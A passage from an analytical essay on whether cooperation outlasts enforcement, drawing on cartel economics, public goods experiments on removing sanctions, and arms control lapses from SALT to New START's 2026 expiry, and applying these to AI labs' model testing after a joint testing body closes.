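Cheating is also easier to detect between two companies. Demand for vitamins was steady and predictable, so if Roche lost beta carotene sales, BASF was the obvious suspect. In a market with four manufacturers, Roche would have had three suspects, and a price war would have punished the innocent ones as well.

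Roche and BASF also fixed the prices of vitamins A and E with other companies, and those prices fell. Friendship can't explain why the same two firms cooperated in one market and competed in another.

However, the carotenoid evidence comes from a single pair of companies, whose prices had only risen since 1980, so they may never have needed a cartel there. Roche, BASF and the third large manufacturer also secretly kept exchanging sales data after 1998 to monitor the market shares they had agreed, but this was not enough to keep prices up in the markets with more suppliers.

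Leading AI labs are in a worse position than the carotenoid makers because there are more than two of them, and a rival can't tell from a price how carefully a lab tested its model. *Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly* (Green, Marshall and Marx, 2013) gives the example of two petrol stations that pay $2 a gallon for fuel. If they can keep talking and checking on each other, they might hold the price at $3. If they can talk only at the start, and each can secretly offer its customers extras, they might manage $2.15. A lapse could leave labs in much the same situation as the second case, with an old agreement about what to do but no continuing check on whether anyone does it. The United States and China are closer to a duopoly, though each would have trouble seeing inside the other's laboratories.

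### What interests depend on

Interests alone don't always determine what a party will do. In the assurance game, two labs with identical interests may both keep testing or both stop, depending on what each expects of the other. A testing body or a norm can change those expectations without changing what either lab wants. In this game, a lab can't predict its rival's choice just by working out what the rival stands to gain, as a realist might suggest, because that gain depends on what the rival expects the first lab to do.

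Interests also leave part of the vitamin case unexplained. Repeated-game theory shows that patient firms can maintain a high price without a cartel, but Green and colleagues explain that it doesn't show how the firms settle on that price. They add that firms with a history of collusion may not need to talk before resuming it. Roche and BASF already had a price and a division of the market when their cartel ended. So even where interest kept cooperation going, the terms may have come from the lapsed agreement.

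Some institutionalists, like Keohane, start by assuming that states are selfish. Mearsheimer replies that realism has "swallowed up" their theory, a line Logan quotes approvingly in *The (Perpetually) False Promise of International Institutions*. This dispute is partly about labels. If a joint body raises *q* from 0.15 to 0.6 and two selfish labs keep testing as a result, both their interests and the body decided the outcome, so closing the body would matter under either theory.

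John Ruggie, another political scientist, challenged Mearsheimer's account of what states want. He agreed that American policymakers pursued power after 1945, but argued that they also had institutional aims for the United Nations, NATO and European unification, and pursued those aims against realist opposition at home.

Governments also sometimes pay to keep a promise, as American ones did when they gave up the revenue from import quotas to avoid openly breaking GATT's rules. Avoiding retaliation may have been worth the money, as a realist can argue, but realists can't assume a hidden benefit whenever somebody gives something up to keep a promise. They need to estimate the gain from a breach before they know whether the promise was kept. For a lab, that might mean using its own forecast of the revenue from releasing a model six weeks early.

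### When a breach would pay and stay hidden

| | Others would notice a breach | A breach would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A breach gains little | All four views expect compliance | All four views expect compliance |
| A breach gains a lot | Compliance if retaliation or disapproval costs more than the gain | Interests and institutions predict a breach; a strong identity or a norm that members accept as right predicts compliance |

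Cooperation clearly points to identity and norms rather than self-interest only when a party could gain by cheating undetected. Canada's undefended border doesn't meet this condition, because each side could easily see what the other was doing. Chemical firms' self-regulation meets it only where a firm could save money by quietly ignoring the industry's code. Distinguishing Keohane's view from Mearsheimer's also requires comparing parties with the same power and temptations, some with a monitoring body and some without.

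The Washington Naval Treaty came close to the last case while it was in force, because larger warships were worth having and inspection was poor. Downs and colleagues cite historians who found that Japan broke the limits systematically and often secretly, and that the United States failed to detect most violations. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20 per cent larger than Japan had announced. American officials knew or suspected some of this, but domestic politics discouraged them from responding.

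This supports the interest-based view, although Japan and the United States had little shared identity to test. The historical record is also likely to be biased towards that view, because historians may find a secret breach in the archives decades later, but a government that had the chance to cheat and never considered it leaves no record. In a laboratory experiment, researchers can record both cheating and restraint, including choices that the other participants never see.

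## Whether cooperation learned under enforcement survives its removal

Economists and psychologists have run many experiments in which people cooperate under threat of a penalty that the experimenter later removes. Most use the public goods game, which extends the prisoner's dilemma to a group. Chen, Pillutla and Yao (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Cooperation Inducing and Maintaining Mechanisms in Public Goods Dilemmas*, give an example with four players. Each receives 1,000 points and decides how many to put into a joint account. The experimenter doubles the account and divides it equally among the four, so a player who contributes a point gets half a point back, while the group gets two.

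Each player ends with 2,000 points if everyone contributes everything, and 1,000 if nobody contributes. A player who free-rides by keeping everything while the other three contribute gets 2,500, and a lone contributor gets 500. For the four labs in the earlier example, the contribution would be the weeks they spend on testing before a release. A selfish player gives nothing, but many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute as long as they believe enough others do.

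A large enough penalty makes it in people's own interest to contribute, so a fall in contributions after it ends doesn't prove that the penalty did harm. To test for harm, researchers need a comparison group that never faced a penalty. If the group that faced the penalty contributes less than the comparison group once it ends, the penalty has weakened voluntary cooperation, which economists call crowding out. If that group contributes more, some of the cooperation learned under the penalty has survived.

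### After the penalties end

In *The Effects of Contracts on Interpersonal Trust* (2002), Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan found that binding contracts hindered trust because people credited their partner's good behaviour to the contract. Non-binding contracts hindered trust less, since a partner who kept to one had evidently chosen to.

*Undermining trust and cooperation* (Mulder and colleagues, 2006) introduced a design called "Removing The Sanction" to test how penalties affect trust and cooperation once they are removed. In three experiments, participants who had played under a sanction trusted their fellow group members less than those who had played without one. The sanction also reduced cooperation when trust had been high to begin with. However, Chen and colleagues report that cooperation in Mulder's experiments was no lower after removal than in groups that had never had a sanction.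 Chen and colleagues suspected this was because participants weren't told what the others had contributed.

Chen and colleagues showed participants everyone's contributions. In their first experiment, 160 students in Hong Kong played in groups of four and could each contribute up to 10 points a round. For five rounds, some groups had a six-point bonus for the highest contributor, and others had a six-point fine for anyone who gave less than five. The next five rounds had no bonuses or fines. Average contributions in the groups that had started with a bonus or fine fell from 5.55 to 3.86, while groups that had never had either averaged 5.34 in the later rounds.

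Their second experiment did not repeat this result. It asked 128 students in the United States to imagine working from home on a shared translation project and to decide how many of their 10 hours a day to spend on it. Some groups had a bonus or a fine in the second of three weeks only. In these groups, contributions rose from 4.45 hours to 6.04, then fell to 3.07. Chen and colleagues emphasise that they ended below their starting level. But contributions in the groups that never had incentives also fell, from 4.89 hours to 3.03, so the incentives seem to have done no lasting harm to cooperation, although they did reduce trust.

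Some groups instead got a moral appeal, an email from their supervisor at the start of the second week about the importance of group work and management's confidence in the team. Their contributions rose from 5.34 hours to 6.28, then fell to 5.01 in the third week. That was still more than the untreated groups contributed, which is encouraging, but only eight groups received the appeal and the third-week difference was not statistically significant at the usual level. An appeal is also hard to withdraw. Chen and colleagues stopped paying bonuses, but nobody told the participants that teamwork no longer mattered.

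In an experiment reported in *What makes a sanction “stick”?* (Nelissen and Mulder, 2012), cooperation fell less when players lost the ability to express disapproval than when they lost the ability to fine each other. The 84 students played for €4 a round. Some could fine other players €1, and others could only tell them that they disapproved. After six rounds the experimenter claimed that a software fault had disabled the sanctions. Average contributions then fell by €1.73 in the groups that could fine and by €0.65 in the groups that could only disapprove. In the last round the disapproval groups still gave €1.56, compared with €0.79 in the fine groups and €0.54 in groups that had never had sanctions.

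An earlier experiment by Masclet and colleagues found that contributions collapsed once participants could no longer express disapproval of each other. Nelissen and Mulder suggest the explanation given for the removal matters. A group that loses its sanctions for no stated reason may conclude that free-riding is now acceptable, but a software fault gives it no reason to think so.

### Weak and strong enforcement

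Milder enforcement might leave more voluntary cooperation intact. *Weak and Strong Formal Institutions in Resolving Social Dilemmas* (Mekvabishvili, 2023) tested this with 183 people in Georgia, most of them from Tbilisi State University. They played in fixed groups, and each player had 20 points a round to keep or contribute. Keeping a point instead of contributing it gained a player 0.625 points. In two treatments, a computer inspected each player with probability 0.9, and players found to have kept points could lose two points for each one kept. The probability of this penalty after an inspection was 0.9 under strong enforcement and 0.1 under weak enforcement.

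The expected fine for keeping a point was therefore 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.62 under strong enforcement, far more than the gain from keeping it. Under weak enforcement it was 0.18, so a selfish player would have contributed nothing. Players under weak enforcement still gave 16.5 points on average, compared with 18.4 under strong enforcement, and none was fined. But their contributions began to decline after the fourth round. Outside audits without penalties, like those in the White House Accord, might similarly work better at first than one would expect from the incentives, then lose their effect.

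Enforcement ended after ten rounds, and contributions dropped to similar levels in both treatments, 9.3 points after weak enforcement and 8.6 after strong. A group that never had enforcement contributed 14.1 points, which Mekvabishvili takes as evidence of crowding out. However, that group played only ten rounds in total, while the others had already played ten when enforcement ended. Contributions in public goods games often decline with experience, so this comparison probably exaggerates the crowding out.

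### Contracts between an employer and a worker

The best evidence of crowding out comes from a different game. An employer offers a wage and asks for a certain level of effort. A worker who accepts chooses an effort level from 1 to 20, and each extra unit of effort costs the worker 7 and earns the employer 35. In a plain wage contract, the employer can't enforce the request, so a selfish worker would always choose 1. In an incentive contract, the employer can add a fine or a bonus, but even the largest fine or bonus can enforce an effort of only 12.

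In a preliminary report, *Performance Incentives and the Dynamics of Voluntary Cooperation*, Gächter, Kessler and Königstein (2008) found that incentive contracts reduced voluntary cooperation after they ended. But they found no lasting harm if people had first used contracts without incentives or had dealt with the same partner throughout. The same-partner result would be encouraging for AI labs, which deal with the same few rivals for years.

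The later version of the paper is less reassuring. *Incentive Contracts Crowd Out Voluntary Cooperation* (Gächter, Kaiser and Königstein, 2024) reports eight experiments with 500 students in Switzerland, with ten rounds under each type of contract. Among people who changed partners every round, average effort was 1.84 after incentive contracts, compared with 4.24 among people who had used only plain contracts. The gap was about half as large, and not statistically significant, when people had used plain contracts before the incentive contracts. But the largest gap was in fixed pairs, all of which had started with plain contracts. Their effort was 12.55 after incentive contracts and 16.91 without them.

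The two versions disagree partly because they measure different things. The 2008 version compares workers' effort at the same wage. In the 2024 version, most of the damage comes from employers, who offered lower wages after using incentive contracts. In fixed pairs, the average accepted wage was 277 after incentives and 391 without them. Workers still rewarded generous wages with more effort, but they received fewer of them. If labs behaved this way, a lab that used to share its test results first might share fewer after the joint body closed, and its rivals would then share fewer too.

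The fixed pairs were about as cooperative after the incentive contracts as before them, with effort of 12.49 before and 12.55 after. Pairs that used only plain contracts began at about the same level, 12.18, but improved as they got to know each other. The pairs with incentive contracts seem to have missed the chance to build trust during those ten rounds. A joint testing body could likewise keep labs or states from building trust, without anyone noticing while it was open.

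Incentive contracts also discouraged effort beyond what they could enforce. When the fine or bonus was large enough to make the requested effort worthwhile, about three-quarters of workers gave exactly that much, and almost none gave more. A lab under a strict testing rule might likewise run every required test and stop looking for dangers the rule doesn't cover.

| Experiment | Scale | Under enforcement | After removal | Never enforced |
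|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, Hong Kong | Points, 0–10 | 5.55 | 3.86 | 5.34 |
| Chen and colleagues, United States | Hours, 0–10 | 6.04 | 3.07 | 3.03 |
| Nelissen and Mulder, fines | Euros, 0–4 | 3.18 | 1.45 | 0.50 |
| Mekvabishvili, strong enforcement | Points, 0–20 | 18.4 | 8.6 | 14.1 |
| Mekvabishvili, weak enforcement | Points, 0–20 | 16.5 | 9.3 | 14.1 |
| Gächter and colleagues, changing partners, no earlier plain contracts | Effort, 1–20 | 6.29 | 1.84 | 4.24 |
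| Gächter and colleagues, changing partners, plain contracts first | Effort, 1–20 | 7.73 | 2.97 | 4.15 |
| Gächter and colleagues, fixed pairs | Effort, 1–20 | 13.70 | 12.55 | 16.91 |

In all eight rows, cooperation fell after enforcement was removed, as the institutional view predicts. There is weaker evidence that it falls below the level among people who never had enforcement. It did in six rows, but one of those gaps isn't statistically significant, and two come from Mekvabishvili's comparison with less experienced players.

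### When past enforcement helps

In other experiments, some of the cooperation survives. Galbiati, Henry and Jacquemet (2018), in *Dynamic effects of enforcement on cooperation*, had participants play a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each with a new partner. After every round, the game had a 75 per cent chance of continuing. Before each game, a random draw decided whether defectors would pay a fine. This randomness makes it easier to isolate the effect of having recently played under fines.

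A fine in the current game raised the likelihood of cooperation by about 36 percentage points, and a fine in the previous game raised it by about 5. Most of the smaller effect came from how the previous partner had behaved. People whose last partner had cooperated were about 13 points more likely to cooperate with the next one, and once Galbiati and colleagues controlled for this, the previous fine itself made almost no difference. A player was also more likely to cooperate if her last partner had faced a fine in the game before they met, even though she hadn't faced it herself.

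Playing under a fine has a real but small effect on cooperation after the fine is removed. In games without a fine, 17 per cent of players cooperated at the start if their previous game had one, compared with 14 per cent if it didn't. When both games had a fine, 52 per cent did, so most of the cooperation disappeared with the fine.

Alexander Peysakhovich and David Rand found a larger role for habit in *Habits of Virtue* (2016). Their participants first played repeated prisoner's dilemmas that were either long enough to make cooperation worthwhile or too short to do so. They then played several one-shot games, including the dictator game, in which one person decides how much money to give to another who has no say. Those who had played the longer games were more generous. However, the prospect of meeting the same partner again had sustained their cooperation, rather than a fine imposed by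 an authority. The experiment is therefore better evidence about labs that learned to cooperate by themselves than about labs that cooperated because a testing body enforced it.

Mekvabishvili describes an experiment by Stagnaro and colleagues (2017) that did use an outside authority. After ten rounds of a public goods game with effective central punishment, people gave more in a dictator game. This may be compatible with the decline in public goods games. A dictator can be generous without trusting anyone because no one else's decision affects the outcome, but a contributor to a public good has to worry that others will stop contributing. Enforcement could make people more willing to cooperate but less confident that others will.

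### What enforcement hides

A later paper by Galbiati, Henry and Jacquemet, *Learning to cooperate in the shadow of the law* (2024), explains how past enforcement could have both good and bad effects. Fines produce more cooperation, and meeting cooperative partners encourages people to cooperate later. But the paper argues that fines also make it difficult to distinguish people who would cooperate anyway from people who are only avoiding the fine, so a partner's cooperation is less reassuring if there was a fine for defecting.

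Their experiment supports this. A player's later cooperation was 10 per cent higher if she had met a partner who cooperated without a fine than if she had met one who defected without a fine. It was only 5 per cent higher if the partner had cooperated under a fine. In early games, players who had experienced fines cooperated less afterwards than those who hadn't. The 2018 paper found the opposite, but it looked only at games late in the experiment, when players had had time to learn how cooperative the others were.

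A fine for skipping tests can make it much harder to tell whether a rival is committed to testing, as an invented example shows. Suppose a lab thinks a rival is equally likely to be committed or an opportunist. Committed labs test nine releases in ten, with or without a fine. Opportunists test eight in ten with a fine and two in ten without one. If the lab sees the rival test a release without a fine, the probability that the rival is committed rises from 50 per cent to 0.45/0.55, or about 82 per cent. With a fine, it rises only to 0.45/0.85, or about 53 per cent. The rival would have to test 13 releases in a row under the fine to give as much evidence of commitment as one tested release without it. At one release a quarter, that would take more than three years.

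On this account, closing a strict testing body does the most damage when the labs were more willing to test than they appeared. Each would have continued if it had known that the others would, but enforcement gave none of them a chance to find out. If most of the labs were opportunists, enforcement would instead have hidden their unwillingness to test, and their rivals would be right to expect them to stop.

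A company that follows a voluntary arrangement such as the White House Accord or the Paris call, even when doing so is expensive, gives its rivals better evidence of its willingness to cooperate than it would by obeying a statute. A record of such behaviour could later help the labs keep cooperating without a binding treaty. However, a company may also follow a voluntary accord to please the government or avoid stricter rules, and rivals who suspect this will treat its compliance as weaker evidence.

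Mekvabishvili's results fit this explanation poorly. Contributions under weak enforcement should have been more reassuring than contributions under strong enforcement, because the weak penalty gave selfish players little reason to contribute. Yet the two sets of groups behaved almost identically after enforcement was removed. One possible reason is that players under weak enforcement overestimated how much the threat was influencing everyone else, since they didn't learn whether other members of their group had been fined.

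### How the removal is announced

If cooperation falls mainly because people expect others to stop, an authority might prevent some of the fall by changing that expectation. *Maintaining cooperation through vertical communication of trust when removing sanctions* (Posten, Uğurlar and colleagues, 2025) tested this in four main experiments and a smaller additional one, with 2,823 participants in total. Americans recruited online played in groups of four, first under a sanction and then without it. Some read that the researchers were removing the sanction because "We trust that most people invest sufficiently." Others read that the researchers did not trust most people to do so, and others got no explanation.

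The message of trust raised contributions whether the sanction being removed was an automatic fine, punishment by an outsider or punishment by a group member. Across the main experiments, contributions were about 25 per cent higher with the message than when the researchers gave no reason for the removal. People who read the message also said they trusted the other players more. Giving no reason was about as bad as expressing distrust, which suggests that people expect the worst when a sanction is removed without explanation.

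In the additional experiment, with 400 participants, the message came from the player who had held the power to punish, and it still worked. The last main experiment compared the message with keeping the sanction, and contributions in the next round were about equally high in both groups. In a third round, when nobody faced a sanction, people who had read the message a round earlier gave more than those whose sanction had just ended.

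These experiments are too short to show whether the effect lasts. Participants played only two or three rounds, with new group members each time, and learned nothing about the results until the end, so nobody who trusted the message could discover that the others were free-riding. With feedback, a false assurance might stop working after one round, and the authority would then find it harder to convince people again. An accurate assurance might become more persuasive as people saw others contributing.

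The temptation to free-ride was also mild. Each player earned 80 tokens if all four contributed fully and 30 if nobody contributed. A lone free-rider earned 90, a gain of 10 tokens, worth only 10 pence. That was a fifth of the 50 tokens each player stood to lose if everybody stopped contributing. In the four-lab example the gain and the loss are equal, so a lab would need much more confidence in its rivals to resist the temptation.

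A testing body about to close could use the finding by publishing the labs' compliance records and explaining why it is closing. A statement such as "The labs have tested every release for three years, including those we didn't require" would be more convincing than a general statement of trust, because it would describe conduct the body hadn't enforced. A government that cut the body's budget and then announced its confidence in the labs would be less believable because it would have an obvious motive, but the announcement would probably still be better than saying nothing.

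### From students to labs

The number of players is one of the more realistic features of these experiments, since there are only a few leading labs, and the United States and China make a group of two. But many of the experiments match strangers who never meet again, while labs remember what their rivals did and expect to deal with them again. Gächter and colleagues studied fixed pairs, which are a better comparison. Their results suggest that long relationships support a lot of cooperation after enforcement ends, but also that enforcement can slow the growth of trust within those relationships.

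Labs would also have some say over the rules, whereas most of these experiments impose the sanction on participants who didn't ask for it. Posten and colleagues cite several studies in which groups voted on their own rules, and the vote gave members a sign of how cooperative the others were. A lab that had campaigned for a testing body with real penalties would have shown some commitment to cooperating before the first test. If it later voted to close the body, its rivals could take that as a sign that its commitment had weakened.

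The information available after enforcement ended is harder to compare. Chen's Hong Kong participants and Mekvabishvili's saw every contribution, so conditional cooperators could react at once to free-riding, while Posten's participants saw none. Labs that lost their testing body would be in between, able to see each other's releases and public reports but not most of the testing. This limited visibility might slow the spread of free-riding, but it would also make it harder for a lab that kept testing to reassure the others.

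The size of the drop in these experiments is a poor basis for predicting what labs would do. A student who contributes risks only a few euros, while a company that delays a release may lose a large part of its market. But a lab that free-rides might also risk a disaster, which a student doesn't. The finding most likely to carry over is that people draw different conclusions from cooperation when they know it was enforced, since a lab has at least as much reason as a student to ask why its rival behaved well.

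### An experiment that would separate the explanations

No experiment described here combines fixed groups, many rounds after removal, imperfect information about what others are doing, and a comparison group with equal experience. A better experiment would keep groups of four together for 20 rounds before any inspections or fines were removed and at least 20 rounds after, without telling players which round would be the last. In the first 20 rounds, some groups would have inspections and fines, some would have inspections whose results everyone saw but no fines, and some would have neither. After that, players would learn of a partner's free-riding with a probability of either 0.6 or 0.15, the two detection rates in the earlier example. Half of the groups would hear a truthful account of how well members had cooperated, and half would hear nothing. In every round, players would also predict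 what the others would do.

If only current information and incentives matter, groups with the same detection rate should cooperate about equally, whatever they experienced before. If enforcement builds habits, groups that had fines should contribute more than groups that never had inspections or fines, even when detection is poor. If fines hide who is willing to cooperate, groups that had inspections without fines should do best after the change, and their members should make more optimistic predictions about each other. A truthful account should then help most in groups where fines had concealed much voluntary cooperation. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with much larger payoffs, and preferably with teams that answer to an investor, before applying the results to labs.

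## What states did after treaties expired and joint bodies closed

Of 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, 218 had ceased to exist by 2015. The 218 lasted 23 years on average, and about half ended within two decades of their founding. The count covers only organisations with at least three member states and a permanent headquarters or secretariat, so it leaves out industry bodies like the Frontier Model Forum.

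Security organisations have ended more often than average, usually during wars or other upheavals, and governments have tended not to replace them. Technical and scientific organisations are less likely to end. When they do, it is often in peacetime, and a new organisation frequently takes over similar work. A joint body for testing AI models would do technical work on a security problem, so its prospects may depend on whether its members see it as a technical organisation or a security one.

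### What outlives a closed organisation

*Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra, Debre and Heinkelmann-Wild, 2023) traces what happened to 26 major organisations after they closed. Other institutions fully replaced nine of them and took over parts of another twelve. The remaining five had no successor: the Warsaw Pact, its economic counterpart Comecon, the Allied commission for the occupied Rhineland after the First World War, a Commonwealth council on air transport and a Central American institute for industrial research. Several of these five had depended on one leading state, and demand for cooperation fell as that state weakened.

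Dijkstra and colleagues scored each closed organisation from 0 to 3 on two scales. The first measures legal and institutional continuity, with one point each if another institution took over the functions for most of the same members, if that institution had a similar structure, and if its legal documents referred to the old organisation. The second measures continuity of assets, with one point each if the successor inherited some property, if it took on much of the staff, and if it received all the assets automatically. GATT scores 3 on both scales because the World Trade Organization took over everything, while the Warsaw Pact scores 0 on both.

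The scores capture connections that a purely legal test misses. Two older datasets, which count an organisation as replaced only if legal documents establish it, classify a fifth of the closed organisations differently. One lists the League of Nations as replaced by the United Nations, and the other lists it as dead. The United Nations Charter doesn't mention the League, but the UN took over the League's Geneva headquarters and about 200 of its officials.

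However, an afterlife in this sense can include years without cooperation. The International Institute of Agriculture in Rome, which collected farming statistics for its members, effectively stopped work in 1939. Its successor, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, began as a commission in Washington in 1943 and moved to Rome only in 1951. Dijkstra and colleagues give the institute one point on each scale because the new organisation did similar work and inherited its library and archives. The scores don't show whether governments kept sharing crop data in between.

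Both scales would also miss cooperation that continues without an institution, which is the kind that matters most here. If the four-lab testing body closed and the labs kept testing one another's models by private arrangement, the body would score 0 on both scales, like the Warsaw Pact. It would score well if a government institute took over its mandate and staff, even if the labs sent the institute only their least interesting models. The finding that 21 of 26 organisations had some afterlife is good evidence that governments usually still want an institution after they close one, as Keohane would expect, but it is little evidence of how they behave without one.

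Successor organisations also choose what to take from a closed body. The European Union kept the satellite centre and research institute of the Western European Union, a defence alliance, and left most of the rest. UNESCO accepted the archives of a closed bureau for informatics but refused its staff, who would have been expensive. If a joint testing body closed, a successor might likewise keep its question sets while its experienced testers found other jobs.

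Most of the organisations with full scores on both scales belonged to groups of states with some sense of community, such as the members of the European project or of the Organisation of African Unity. Shared identity may have made those governments more willing to rebuild. But the new organisations also had nearly the same members as the old ones, which by itself makes it easier to hand over buildings and staff.

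To see what states do without a replacement, it is better to look at treaties whose limits lapsed while the weapons remained.

### The SALT limits

The SALT I Interim Agreement, which froze American and Soviet missile launchers, expired after five years, on 3 October 1977. In late September each government declared that it would do nothing inconsistent with the agreement while they negotiated SALT II, if the other showed similar restraint. Neither statement was a treaty, but both sides kept to the freeze until they signed SALT II in June 1979. The Soviet Union continued to retire older missile submarines as new ones entered service. The United States had little to give up, because it had no new launchers ready that would have exceeded its ceiling.

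SALT II never came into force because the US Senate didn't ratify it, but both sides largely observed its limits until 1986, according to *The End of Treaty Nostalgia*, an opinion article in Just Security. Ronald Reagan had called the treaty fatally flawed before he became president. In office, he promised not to undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. In 1985 he decided to dismantle an older submarine with 16 missile tubes so that a new one wouldn't take the United States over one of the treaty's ceilings.

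President Reagan accused the Soviet Union of violating the SALT II treaty, including by testing a second new type of land-based missile when the treaty allowed only one. In May 1986 he announced that the United States would no longer base its decisions on the SALT limits, and in November it exceeded one of them by equipping another bomber with cruise missiles. The Soviet Union said it would stay within the limits for the time being.

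An important exception is that the Soviet Union never made the one large cut set out in SALT II. In 1979 it declared 2,504 launchers and bombers, and the treaty would have required it to come down to 2,250 by the end of 1981. The unratified treaty helped keep both arsenals near their existing size without producing that cut, as Downs and colleagues, who consider SALT shallow, would expect.

The SALT limits outlasted their legal basis, but both governments still had good information about each other's weapons and a working forum for complaints. They could count silos, submarines and bombers by satellite, and the ABM Treaty, still in force, prohibited them from interfering with each other's satellites. The joint commission they had set up in 1972 to discuss compliance also continued to meet.

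The gap between START and New START was similar. START expired on 5 December 2009, and its inspections ended. New START was signed four months later and came into force 10 months after that. The American and Russian presidents had promised to work in the spirit of the old treaty until the new one was ready, and a looser 2002 treaty limited warheads in the meantime. Neither country had much reason to build missiles that the next treaty would require it to destroy.

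Just Security uses this history to reject the common claim that New START's expiry ended 50 unbroken years of binding limits. Just Security is right about the law, and the long gap after SALT I shows that an arms race doesn't have to begin as soon as a treaty ends.

### Battleships after 1936

Cooperation sometimes ends when the treaty does. The Washington Naval Treaty and the London Naval Treaty of 1930, which had extended its limits to smaller warships, both expired on 31 December 1936. Japan had given notice two years earlier that it would end the Washington treaty, because it wanted equality with Britain and the United States, which were each allowed five tons of battleships for every three of Japan's. Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day it was free to do so.

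Britain, the United States and France tried to save part of the system of naval limits with a new treaty in 1936. It dropped the limits on the total size of each navy, but kept a limit of 35,000 tons on any one battleship and required the parties to tell each other what they planned to build. Japan refused to join. In November 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, behind screens that hid it.

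Early in 1938, Britain, France and the United States asked Japan whether it was building battleships of more than 35,000 tons, and Japan declined to answer. The three didn't know how large the Japanese ships were, so they had to act on the refusal alone, and they used an escape clause in their own treaty to raise the limit to 45,000 tons. Institutionalists expect this kind of failure when states stop getting information about each other.

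Japan's navy, though, had started designing these ships in 1934, the year Japan gave notice, so the lack of information didn't cause the programme. Japan left the treaty because it wanted a bigger fleet. Anyone comparing shipbuilding before and after 1936 would therefore mistake the result of an earlier decision for an effect of the lapse.

### Missiles that the INF Treaty had banned

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and the treaty's inspections ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and after five years of argument the United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019.

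American intelligence had detected the missile without inspectors, so a low chance of discovery can't explain why Russia continued with it. For years Russia faced almost no penalty for being caught, because the United States kept to the treaty until 2019. The detection condition assumes that a party that discovers a breach responds at once.

Sixteen days after leaving the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have prohibited. Russia promised not to deploy such missiles in any region unless the United States did so first. NATO dismissed the promise, saying that Russia had already deployed them. Russia offered mutual inspections in 2020, but the two sides did not agree on them. The United States sent a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines in 2024, and in August 2025 Russia declared its moratorium on deployment over.

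The United States had destroyed its old missiles of this type and needed time to develop new ones, so the almost five years before the American deployment are weak evidence of restraint. It also had a reason to want the missiles that was unrelated to Russia. Just Security points out that the treaty did not limit China, which had built up large numbers of them over 20 years. Finke expects an AI treaty to face the same problem if a state outside it starts to catch up.

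### New START since February 2026

New START's inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia stopped exchanging data in 2023. The treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. According to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections*, both governments said after 2023 that they were still observing these limits.

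The inspections mattered more for the warheads than for the missiles. Satellite images can show how many silos and submarines a state has, but not how many warheads each missile carries. Under New START each side could make up to ten visits a year to bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base the host said how many warheads each missile had, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. If a state secretly added warheads to 40 of its 400 missiles of one kind, and all ten inspections checked a random missile of that kind, the chance of finding at least one overloaded missile in a year would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. With only 20 overloaded missiles, it would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

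Without inspections, small breaches are the hardest to rule out. In January 2025 the US State Department told Congress that it could not confirm Russia had stayed within the warhead limit throughout 2024, and that Russia might have exceeded it slightly at times. The department was highly confident that there had been no large breach.

In 2025 President Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that President Trump didn't commit to this, and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio said real arms control had to include China. Fox News quotes Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's head of arms control, as saying that an extension would not have benefited the United States even if the law had allowed one.

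On the day New START expired, Axios reported that negotiators had discussed informally observing its limits for at least another six months. The next day the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, replied that it was "hard to imagine any informal extension in this sphere", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). But Russia soon adopted something very similar on its own. TASS's *Moratorium on exceeding New START remains as long as US complies — Lavrov* reports that on 11 February Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told the Russian parliament that a moratorium on exceeding the limits would last only as long as the United States also stayed within them. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* also records this commitment.

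In *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, former Pentagon official Mark Schneider (2026) defends the American refusal, objecting that Putin's offer included no verification and came from a government that had been violating the treaty. He is right that nobody could have checked Russia's warheads. But refusing the offer didn't bring the inspectors back, and without a promise from Russia, the United States couldn't accuse it of breaking one. The refusal makes more sense if Washington wanted to keep the option of a larger arsenal because of China.

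The talks that both sides called for in February have not begun. In July, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said the United States had chosen an arms race, Vedomosti reported. In August, six months after the treaty expired, a source told Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in further initiatives. Putin said the declaration from the November summit in Shenzhen set no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply, according to The Korea Times. The next day, Ryabkov told reporters there were no grounds to expect formal arms control talks, either with Washington alone or with China as well, Kommersant reported. On 26 November, the Russian news agency Bashinform quoted Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov as saying that no three-way consultations on nuclear risks were planned yet.

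As of December 2026, there is no clear public evidence that either side has exceeded the limits, and the two sides exchange no data that could confirm that both are within them. Published estimates don't resolve the question. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *United States nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that about 1,770 American warheads were deployed in February. That figure isn't directly comparable with the treaty's limit of 1,550, because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry and didn't cover the short-range bombs in Europe. For Russia, analysts assume that each of its largest missiles carries five warheads, partly because Russia has said it will stay within the limits, so their estimate can't be used to check whether it has.

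The United States and Russia could both have exceeded the expired treaty's limits by now. Knox (2026) calculates in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, that they could field hundreds of extra weapons within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years. *Russian Nuclear Weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Russia could increase its deployed warheads by up to 60 per cent. The quickest way to do this is to load stored warheads onto missiles that have room for them. In March the US Air Force tested a land-based missile with two unarmed re-entry vehicles, the parts that carry warheads. Defense Daily's *Two Re-Entry Vehicles Featured In Latest Minuteman III Test, AFGSC Says* connects the test with a possible rethink of how many warheads these missiles should carry, but the test does not show that the United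 States has deployed more.

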